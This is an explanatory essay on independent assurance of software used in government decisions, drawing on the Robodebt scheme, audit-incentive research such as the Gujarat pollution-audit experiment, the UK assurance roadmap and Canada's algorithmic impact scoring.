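# Independent Assurance of AI Used in Government Decisions: Assessors, Risk-Based Checking, Powers to Require Fixes, and Sanctions

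## What assurance of government AI means and why outside checks are proposed

Governments use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a pension, visa or care package, and whom the police visit. Independent assurance means that people outside the responsible agency gather evidence about this software and judge it, so that ministers, courts and the public can tell how far to trust it. Some of the software is artificial intelligence in the current sense, but much of it is older and simpler. Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme whose failure has the fullest public record, used no machine learning.

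### The vocabulary of checking

A passenger lift in a block of flats illustrates the different kinds of checking. The manufacturer tests the lift before shipping it, which is first-party checking. The building's owner sends an engineer to try it before paying, which is second-party checking, by a customer with a stake in the result. Third-party checking is done by an inspector who did not make or sell the lift and does not run it. When the inspector checks the maintenance log and load tests against a written standard, the work is an audit. The certificate on the wall is certification, a formal statement that the lift met the standard on a given day. The inspecting body also needs accreditation, which is formal recognition that it is competent and impartial.

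The same roles exist for software. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is. It notes that developers, the organisations that deploy their systems and independent firms can all do this. In government, the first party is usually a supplier, and the second is the agency that uses the system and answers for its decisions. Lifts change slowly, but an agency can change its software overnight and a parliament can change the law that the software applies, so a certificate may soon be out of date.

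### Automated decisions, written rules and learned models

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make an official decision or materially shape one. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025), a study of automated government in the United Kingdom, describes a range of such software. Some systems only summarise information and set out options for an official. Others recommend a single outcome, or carry one out unless somebody overrides it. The most automated systems reach and execute the decision with no human involved. Some scholars define ADM more narrowly. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), for example, excludes automation that aids a human decision without effectively replacing it. The wider definition suits a discussion of checking better, because an official who accepts nearly every recommendation adds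 little protection.

A rules-based system carries out instructions that people wrote. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper by an independent member of the Australian parliament, gives the example of a tool that calculates and pays a patient's rebate after a visit to the doctor. Developers build a learned model by running a training procedure that adjusts its numerical settings until its outputs fit past cases, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. A checker can in principle read a rules-based system line by line and compare it with the statute, but mostly has to test a learned model on cases. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that government software is becoming harder to understand as agencies move from written rules to statistical models and then to machine learning and generative AI.

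Outside checks should also cover automated decision-making (ADM) that uses no AI. According to Chaney, most ADM in the Australian government is of this kind, and the December 2025 version of the government's mandatory policy on responsible AI does not cover it.

### Why government use is a special case

Unlike a shopper who distrusts a store's pricing software, a person who depends on a public benefit cannot go elsewhere. Chaney lists this inability to opt out among the features that set government automated decision-making (ADM) apart.

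To be valid, a public decision also needs the support of a statute or some other legal power, so accuracy alone does not make a system acceptable. If a statute calls for actual income, software that estimates people's incomes well on average could still produce invalid decisions every time.

Automation can also spread a mistake more widely. If programmers build a caseworker's misreading of a rule into software, it affects everyone whose circumstances trigger it, not just the people whose files that caseworker handles, and at whatever speed the agency chooses. Carney reports that the Australian scheme went from about 20,000 manually calculated debts a year to 20,000 automated ones a week.

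### How Robodebt worked

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and collected debts, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme came about. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

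DHS had compared its records with tax data for years, but before Robodebt a mismatch only started an investigation. Each year staff picked the roughly 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment, read them, contacted the recipients and, where doubt remained, required employers to supply detailed pay information. Under Robodebt, the tax figure itself became the main evidence. Software compared it with the income the person had declared and, if the two differed, DHS wrote to the person asking for an explanation online. If the person didn't give a satisfactory explanation, the software spread the employer's total evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had reported, which could be as vague as the whole tax year. Wherever this average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, DHS assumed it had overpaid them for that fortnight and raised a debt for the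 part of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have removed.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. The employer gives the whole tax year as the period of work, so the software divides the $13,000 on the tax record by 26 and finds $500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefit. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the software calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × ($500 − $150) = $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 over the 13 fortnights, even though the student owes nothing.

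DHS also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe a debt, for periods up to five years back, although the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months and some employers had closed. DHS deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online, and it sent letters to former recipients at addresses that could be years out of date. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect averaging in most cases. People who did reply could also be harmed, because DHS did not warn those who logged on and confirmed that their annual total was correct that it would then average it. DHS added a 10 per cent penalty to the debt and recovered money by cutting current benefits, using debt collectors and taking tax refunds.

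The Social Security Act set entitlement by what a person actually received each fortnight. Lawyers inside DSS pointed this out in late 2014, before the scheme existed. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 still did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary.

According to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 repaid about $751 million. Carney, drawing on the Royal Commission's report, counts 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation, and two months later ministers stopped raising debts based on averages alone. The Federal Court of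 Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records the government's consent to a declaration that a debt decision based solely on averaged tax data, with no other evidence of steady earnings, "was not validly made". The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

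Robodebt was a rules-based system. Its central step, averaging income, was a division that anyone could do on a pocket calculator. Carney thinks it a stretch to call the scheme automated decision-making, since the Department of Human Services had mostly automated an existing matching exercise and withdrawn the human investigators. The software had ordinary bugs, sometimes deleting income that people had already declared and counting earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But the averaging worked as its designers intended and would have passed a test against the specification.

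### What the ordinary safeguards missed

Agencies check their own work. DHS ran pilots, but it launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating them and without testing any of the screens on users. Better testing would have caught the bugs but probably not the averaging, because internal testers usually check whether a system meets its specification, and here the specification was at fault. The DSS lawyers asked the right question and answered it correctly, but they had no means of stopping a measure that belonged to a package expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) also found that a DHS manager intentionally misled DSS officials while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet proposal.

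Individual appeals did not promptly stop the scheme, though they look like a stronger protection. A recipient could appeal a debt for free to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered both the facts and the law. Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, correctly ruled the averaging unlawful in March 2017, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, and around 210 first-level rulings went against the scheme. It continued for more than two years after that first ruling.

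Appeals to the tribunal could correct few Robodebt debts because, by Carney's calculation, only about one decision in 2,000 ever reached it. A person first had to suspect an error and then get through DHS's internal reviews, and DHS often avoided issuing the formal final decision needed for an appeal. Each ruling also settled only one person's case. First-level hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish its reasons. The government never appealed a loss, and the Royal Commission concluded that this was to avoid a public hearing and a ruling with consequences for the whole scheme. No one kept count of the appeals, and DHS had not labelled Robodebt cases, so staff had to find the relevant appeals for the inquiry by searching debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings.

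An appeal can fail more directly when the reviewer has to use the same software. Chaney, relying on press reports about aged-care assessments, describes reviewers who can reassess the person and re-enter the answers but are not allowed to change the result the program calculates. An appeal would therefore repeat any error caused by the program itself.

A court can strike down a practice for everybody, and litigation finally ended Robodebt. But a court can't act until somebody sues. Carney contrasts the years this took for Robodebt with a 1977 challenge to another unlawful benefits policy, which reached a High Court ruling within months. Judges also depend on what the parties present. Many internal documents about Robodebt had not come out in the class action by its first settlement in 2021, as Beach notes. They became public only through the Royal Commission, which the government set up after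 a change of ruling party. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards see a similar weakness in Britain and propose that audits of the software inform judicial review. Finally, a court in such a case rules on legality. Carney doubts there would have been any realistic way to stop a lawful scheme with Robodebt's flaws, for instance one with a plain mathematical error.

The remaining check is the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against government and can open an inquiry without waiting for one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation is the most uncomfortable case for anyone who proposes outside checks, because it shows that a formally independent investigator can still end up repeating the agency's account of itself. DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Ombudsman investigated. In April the office concluded that the system was operating consistently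 with the law, and DHS resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Royal Commission, in Carney's account, also found that the office left strong powers unused and kept its doubts about legality out of its reports.

Outsiders could spot the error. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy professor, warned about the averaging in 2017. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking that "they can't possibly have done that". Tribunal members also saw the error, and the department's lawyers had seen it before they did. None of them had both a view of the whole scheme and the authority to stop it.

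### The argument that existing law is enough

This history also supports a case against adding new assessors. Australian law already prohibited what DHS did. The legal advice was right, the tribunal applied the law correctly, and a court case ended the scheme. On this reading, the fault lay with officials who hid advice and ignored rulings, and the remedy is to enforce the duties they already had. New assessors would cost money, slow useful automation and be just as easy to mislead.

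Several reforms follow that logic. Carney describes a new tribunal that can publish significant first-level rulings and refer systemic problems to ministers; departments then have three months to report what they have done. Since 2025, agency heads and their staff have had a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations of its own because it judged that changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman should prevent a recurrence. But that judgement was about the corrupt conduct it had found, so it is little evidence of whether the changes would prevent honest mistakes in software.

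Some evidence suggests that enforcement has improved. After a 2024 tribunal ruling on how DSS had allocated earnings to payment periods, officials suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably quickly. But the tribunal never picked up a second fault, in software that cancelled jobseekers' payments without proper legal authority from April 2022. The responsible department acted on that fault itself, but late. Enforcement has been worse in Britain, where Carney recounts that the government declined to change Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, after adverse findings about how the system handled irregular earnings. The government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much. Appeal bodies also have less time to look for patterns than they did. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey 2026) reports that large language models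 have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints offices.

The opposing case seems right that Robodebt needed no new prohibition, but it is weaker on timing. Every reform that relies on an appeal begins after the software has made its decisions, and depends on the tiny share of people who contest them. Administrative law sets out what a system must do but does not provide for anyone to inspect it before launch. The Royal Commission wanted the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decision-making.

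### The parts of a regime, in order

A full assurance regime would start long before a system's first decision. The agency would register the system and assign it a risk tier based on the harm it could cause, and the tier would determine which checks it must pass. An accredited assessor would carry out the work. Because there will be more systems than assessors, someone would have to decide how much time to spend on each system.

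Next, in a code review, the assessor reads and runs the program and its business rules to check whether they do what the law requires. For Robodebt, this would have meant comparing one line of division with an Act that refers to actual fortnightly income. An outcome audit then runs real or invented cases through the system, including cases of people who worked for half the year, and measures who gets a wrong answer and by how much. Based on those results, an approving body grants a licence, grants one with conditions, or refuses.

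Checking continues once the system is in use, because software, law and the population all change, and because complaints and appeals can reveal problems if someone collects them in one place. When a fault appears, a binding order can require the agency to change, suspend or withdraw the system. The remedy must also cover past decisions, including those about people who never appealed. Sanctions are the last step, for an agency that conceals a fault or disobeys an order. They are hard to design because a fine on a public body takes money from the public it serves.

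## Who the assessors should be and who should pay them

An assessor needs enough skill to understand an agency's software, a right to see it, and nothing to lose by reporting problems. Official auditors, ombudsmen and regulators already check parts of what agencies do. A government can also hire private firms, or open its systems to universities and campaign groups. None of these is strong in all three respects, so much depends on the terms they work under.

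### The candidates

Legal powers differ from country to country, so this comparison is of typical cases.

| Candidate | Independence from the agency | Technical skill | Access to the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme audit institution | High; it usually answers to parliament | Growing, but few specialists | Strong powers over agency records, less certain over a supplier's code | Examines few systems, usually after launch, and can only recommend |
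| Ombudsman | High in law | Usually low | Strong powers over agency records | Tends to wait for complaints |
| Data-protection or sector regulator | Fairly high, though some inspectorates sit inside a ministry | Good within its own subject | Strong within its remit | The remit covers only part of what can go wrong |
| Private firm | Low if the agency hires it | Often the highest | Whatever the contract allows | Wants the agency's next contract |
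| University or civil society group | High, unless the agency funds it | Uneven, excellent in places | Usually none by right | Picks its own subjects and cannot insist on answers |

A supreme audit institution is a country's official auditor of public spending. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) shows how one can assess software. The Dutch government had no common set of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the court drew one up in 2021 in consultation with government bodies. It then applied the requirements to nine systems, which ranged from a simple tool for sending traffic fines to the right address to a police system that forecasts where and when crime is likely. Only three systems met them all. The police did not check their system for bias, and the office for identity data could not independently verify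 that its software judged passport photographs correctly. The state secretary for digitisation promised action, but the court found the responses of the police and the migration service worrying. It called on the responsible minister to take the matter up with them, which is about the most an audit office can usually do.

Auditors of this kind can also check a supplier's own evidence. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a facial recognition system that people will have to use to prove their identity before reaching some online services. The supplier had tested it for bias, but on a sample that was too small and did not represent Ontario's population, and the ministry had not followed this up. The auditors also looked at "AI scribes", generative AI programs that draft a clinician's notes. By then the province had already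 approved 20 suppliers, even though 11 of them had submitted no third-party audit report or security certification and its own evaluators had found mistakes in the notes that most of the suppliers' programs produced.

Ombudsmen are just as independent on paper, but people rarely complain to them about software as such. They complain about being checked repeatedly, or about a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody corrects, according to the *Letter of Concern* (2026) from Ombudsman Metropool, a Dutch ombudsman. The letter also expresses concern that ombudsmen mostly react, when the subject calls for money and expertise before harm occurs. Even when an ombudsman opens an inquiry, it may not examine the software. HelloCare (2026), an Australian aged-care news site, reports critics' objection that an ombudsman's investigation into a care assessment tool covers complaints but not the algorithm. The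 Commonwealth Ombudsman went further in August 2025, more than three years after the unlawful cancellation of jobseekers' payments began, with a report on those automatic cancellations. The office urged all agencies to keep testing whether their systems still match the law, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*.

Regulators vary more in how thoroughly they check. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, chose 11 councils when it looked into the software that councils use in handling benefit claims, and found no evidence of harm. But Local Government Lawyer quotes an official saying that many of the software's providers had "confirmed" that it was a simple algorithm without machine learning. A supplier's description of its own product is weak evidence. Dutch inspectors made a more thorough check of a statistical tool that the probation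 service uses in some 44,000 cases a year to estimate whether someone will reoffend. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the formulas for convicted people and for suspects had been swapped since 2018, and that the tool relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. Judges were using the resulting reports in sentencing. An inspectorate familiar with the service is well placed to spot such errors, though this swap had lasted for years.

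Private firms have much of the technical skill, and an agency can hire one, as Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review its jobseeker penalty system. But the client can shape the result. HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job applicants, paid a consultancy for an audit. The auditors reviewed the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

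Universities and civil society groups have made some of the best-known discoveries about biased software, often without anyone's permission. Before *Gender Shades*, an audit by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, the US standards institute had for years run official tests of facial recognition without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. When it measured these differences in 2019, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. But outsiders who collect their own data risk legal threats. Academics are also drawn to questions new enough to publish, so they are unlikely to do routine checks, such as whether a pension calculator still follows last year's amendment.

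### The terms of an audit

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the source of these examples of private and academic audits, also compares 13 American audit schemes in fields such as company accounts, organic food and nursing homes. In four of the ten that count as third-party schemes, a regulator chooses and pays the auditor. In the other six, the organisation under audit does both. All six require accredited auditors, but only two make auditors rotate between clients.

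Raji and colleagues argue that an audit differs little from self-checking if the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor, decides the questions and controls access, and if little has to happen afterwards. Calling an audit "third-party" is therefore not very informative without those details.

The evidence is strongest on who chooses and pays the assessor. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones, and emissions-testing stations that have more opportunities to sell a customer other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. The second finding should worry governments, because the consultancies that could audit a department's software often want its other work too. Across nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories and premises, auditors were also more lenient at places they had inspected before. Forcing auditors to rotate is a doubtful remedy, because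 they take their knowledge of the client with them when they leave, which could be a serious loss for a benefits system with decades of accumulated code.

Whoever sets an audit's scope can keep it from finding problems without altering its results. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, helped frame the questions in its own audit. An assessor of Robodebt confined to cybersecurity or server performance would not have examined the income averaging. Raji and colleagues recommend tying audit questions to existing law, so that an auditor asks whether a system breaks a particular section of a housing statute instead of whether it is biased in general. This approach suits public decisions well.

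AI audits lag furthest behind on access to information. All 13 schemes give auditors some route to confidential information, while people who audit algorithms often have none. Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for refusing access, because access can be indirect. In the US standards institute's facial recognition tests, companies let the testers run their models through a controlled interface without handing the models over. Such access would be enough to measure errors, but an assessor who has to compare business rules with a statute needs to read the rules.

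The last choice is what happens to the report once it is finished. Raji and colleagues propose a register of audits, with summaries open to the public or to vetted applicants, so that a client cannot hide a bad result. Some delay in publication may be justified. The board that oversees American company auditors keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the defects within 12 months. An agency could have a similar period to repair a security hole, but secrecy would be much harder to defend while a system was still raising unlawful debts.

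### The Gujarat experiment

Much of this evidence compares auditors who differ in more ways than one. A better test is to change the terms auditors work under at random and measure what happens. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on such a test of factory pollution audits, carried out over two years with the pollution control board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

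A court had required certain factories since 1996 to hire outside auditors, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollution and reported to the board. The scheme's rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors had to hold technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

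The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old rules and put 233, selected by lottery, under new ones. Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks: the more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

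Auditors under the old system often reported false readings. They reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but back-checks found 59 per cent of plants over it. They also placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, between three quarters of it and the limit itself, while back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

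Under the new rules that share fell by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent. Firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. This result is less solid than the one on honesty. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge it. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts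 the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. The dirtiest plants made the reductions, and Duflo and colleagues think this is because honest reports were likely to get those plants punished. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

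The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts needed one another. Without back-checks, auditors could simply keep the higher fees as profit or share them with the plant. With back-checks but no assignment, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. If fees didn't cover the cost of an audit, assigned auditors would still invent readings. There is some separate evidence for the bonus, because reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped just when it began. However, everyone under those rules became eligible at the same time, so this comparison is not randomised.

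The board's later experience shows the risk of introducing a reform in parts. It approved the changes in 2012 and, after waiting for the court's consent, introduced them in 2015. Its software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed charge. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the organisation that funded the trial, found that the board had still not introduced on-site back-checks and that officials read the reports themselves instead. A former official recalled that the board took up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. If the researchers are right that the parts depend on one another, Gujarat's permanent scheme may well perform worse than the one they tested.

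### From factory smoke to government software

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors in every third-party audit market have poor incentives to tell the truth, but they caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The general lesson about incentives seems likely to hold for government software, because the car-inspection and supplier studies also support it. There is much less reason to expect false reports to fall by 80 per cent.

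Auditing government AI differs from auditing pollution in what the auditor measures. A factory's discharge has a legal limit and a standard test, so two honest technicians should get similar readings. But honest lawyers may disagree about whether a business rule reflects a statute, and a back-check then only adds another opinion. For these legal questions, a panel that reads both assessors' reasons may be the best available substitute. Back-checks of a program's test results are quite practical, and easier than repeating a pollution test. Smoke changes from day to day, but a second team can run the same version of a program on the same cases and should get the same answers, at least from a rules-based system.

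Random assignment also worked in Gujarat because the plants were numerous and mostly alike. Nearly nine in ten were textile factories, and an audit visit took about a day. A government may have only one pension system, and only three or four firms able to understand it. Choosing among them at random every year would keep bringing in assessors who don't know the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a lot about a client. Even then, it is essential that the agency can neither pick nor dismiss its assessor.

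A central pool is harder to keep independent in government than it was in Gujarat, where the regulator was separate from the factories and had no share in their profits. A government department's assessor would be paid from public money under any arrangement, and the ministers who control that money may want the system to go ahead. Robodebt was a savings measure, so a finance ministry that held the pool and chose the assessor would have been hiring someone to test its own measure. For real separation, an office that answers to parliament would have to hold the pool and choose the assessor, and ministers could not be able to cut its budget after a bad report.

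The drop in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to government AI, because it relied on a regulator that could disconnect a factory's electricity. The people who receive an honest report on an agency's software may have no comparable power, and the Dutch police's response to the Court of Audit is not encouraging.

The evidence favours dividing the job among several groups. An audit office or similar body would choose and pay the assessor and set the questions. Private firms and university teams would do most of the technical work, and a different team would repeat a randomly chosen part of it. Civil society groups would get the published report and enough access to challenge it. No one has tried this whole arrangement on government software, so its cost and its effect on accuracy are unknown.

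### Accreditation and the British roadmap

Whoever picks the assessors has to be able to tell good ones from bad. Even honest, qualified people disagree. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions differed 60 per cent of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Strict occupational licensing has less support, as it tends to reduce the number of practitioners without clearly improving their work. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation, backed by an oversight board that can discipline auditors. They also warn that very detailed standards can turn auditors into box-tickers.

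In the most developed formal route for AI, a certification firm audits an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001. This is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what the certification firm must be able to do, including the AI knowledge its auditors need. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. A national accreditation body then checks the certification firm. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

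The certificate covers only the organisation's procedures, which is narrower than what a benefit recipient would want to know. A department with well-run procedures could still apply the wrong income test to every claim. The certificate would help the recipient only if the procedures required someone to compare the software with the statute and the certifier checked how well they had done it.

Britain's 2025 roadmap is the fullest government plan for building up a supply of assessors. The UK government counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market, employing about 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and thought this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of that market. The figures also do not measure quality. The roadmap cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum,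 a research group, that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm, and notes that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

To raise standards, the government considered certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying methods such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with individuals because methods were changing too quickly to certify, and firms offered such different services that common requirements would be hard to write. It thought that creating a regulated profession immediately might be premature, so it began with a code of ethics and a description of the skills needed.

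Progress since then has been slow but real. In June 2026 ministers announced a consortium led by BCS, the British professional body for computing. Its members include UKAS, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches the social effects of AI) and the national standards body. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year: a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering practitioners, a statement of the information assessors need, and recommendations on data standards and how the profession should grow. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

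None of this obliges a public agency to use an assessor or to open its systems to one. The plan mostly aims to help a commercial market grow, which leaves the client choosing and paying the assessor. Certification may not solve that problem, since Gujarat's auditors were certified and qualified too. The companies under assessment will also have a say in shaping the profession. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the trade association's role as leading an advisory group for the companies that build, buy and deploy AI. These companies have useful knowledge, particularly about what information they can safely share, but they also have an obvious interest in undemanding rules.

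### Whether there are enough assessors

A practical objection to independent assurance is that too few people are qualified to do it. A good assessor of a benefits system needs to understand software, statistics and administrative law, and British assurance firms already report trouble finding staff with the full range of skills. Public bodies would have to compete with banks and AI companies for these people. If every agency had to commission its own independent review, most would probably get a poor one or wait a long time.

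Public bodies can pool assessors because many of them use the same products. Suppose 40 councils run the same benefits software and a thorough review takes 60 working days. Separate reviews would take 2,400 working days in total, while one joint review, plus five days in each council to check its local settings and data, would take 260. Councils could share the cost, and a permanent team could learn from each case. The Dutch Court of Audit did something similar on a small scale when it wrote one set of requirements and used it for nine very different systems. Team members also don't each need every skill if a lawyer and a programmer can work on the same file.

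Pooling has risks. A mistake in a joint review reaches all 40 councils. Ontario approved 20 scribe suppliers through a single bidding process, so a mistake there could have spread across its health service. That is a reason to spend some of the saved time on back-checks. A pool managed by the agencies would also bring back the old conflict of interest, since they could drop an assessor they found difficult. And pooling does little for a one-off system such as a national visa program, because no other agency runs one and could share the review.

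When the researchers in Gujarat offered a fee that covered the work, more auditors applied than were needed in both years. But those auditors existed because a court had required audits for more than a decade. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, two other Indian states that considered the Gujarat model, did not adopt it, and 3ie lists the lack of an existing body of auditors as one of the obstacles. A government that waits for enough assessors before it requires any checks may therefore wait indefinitely. It could instead start by requiring checks only for the few systems that could do the most harm, and extend the requirement as the profession grows.

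## Deciding how much checking a system needs

Governments usually sort systems into risk tiers so that they can start by checking the ones that could do the most harm. Canada, the European Union, the United States and Australia have all written rules for this, but they measure risk differently, and only Canada's rules clearly cover the kind of software that ran Robodebt.

### What makes a system risky

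Severity is how much one wrong decision harms the person it concerns. A mistake in a rebate for a doctor's visit may cost a patient $20, while a wrong refusal of home care can put someone in hospital. It also matters whether the agency can undo the harm. A tax office can refund money with interest, but no agency can give back months someone spent in immigration detention.

Small errors matter too if they reach enough people. An error of $5 in each of a million payments adds up to $5 million, yet few recipients would bother to appeal, so checking the software may be the only way to find it. The same error also does more harm to vulnerable people. A debt of $2,275 is a nuisance to a well-paid engineer but may cost a student several weeks' rent. People who are ill or afraid of the agency are also less likely to challenge a mistake.

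Automation raises the risk when it removes someone who would have noticed errors. Chaney's signs of a high-risk use include minimal human oversight, complexity, and a significant effect on a person's rights, such as cancelling a welfare payment.

Complexity makes mistakes more likely and harder to find, but it is a poor guide to how much harm they do. A rating based mainly on technical sophistication would have put Robodebt near the bottom, even though it harmed enough people to belong near the top.

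### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to "any system, tool, or statistical model" that federal institutions use to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. Its definition explicitly includes rules-based systems, and it covers software that only assists an official. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of an administrative decision. A system like Robodebt would therefore have needed a rating in Canada.

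Departments rate their systems with an online questionnaire. In the version of May 2026, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes, 65 questions measure risk and 41 measure mitigation, meaning what the department is doing to reduce the risk. The risk questions can add up to 169 points:

| Subject of the risk questions | Questions | Maximum points |
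|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automation and the legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System, including who built it and what it can do | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its results | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people's rights, health, finances and so on, and how long it lasts | 20 | 52 |
| Data, including its sources and the use of personal information | 16 | 55 |

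The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. Four of them, together worth 10 points, ask whom the department consulted. The other 37 questions cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of the maximum, the system's raw risk score falls by 15 per cent. Otherwise it stays the same. The maximum is 77 points, so a department with 62 points gets the full deduction and one with 61 gets none. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels.

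Suppose a department is building software that recommends whether to renew disability payments. The software scores 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 6 for the type of decision, 30 for impact and 25 for data. Its raw score is 90, or 53 per cent of the maximum, which is Level III. With 61 mitigation points, it stays at Level III. If the department improves its record-keeping enough to earn a 62nd mitigation point, the software's score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45 per cent of the maximum, which is Level II.

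The level matters because it determines what the department must do. The main requirements, as the directive stood in 2024, were these:

| Level | Score | Expert review before launch | Human role | Approval | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None | Plain-language notice |
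| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Department's deputy head | Notice and a published description of the system |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board | Notice and a published description of the system |

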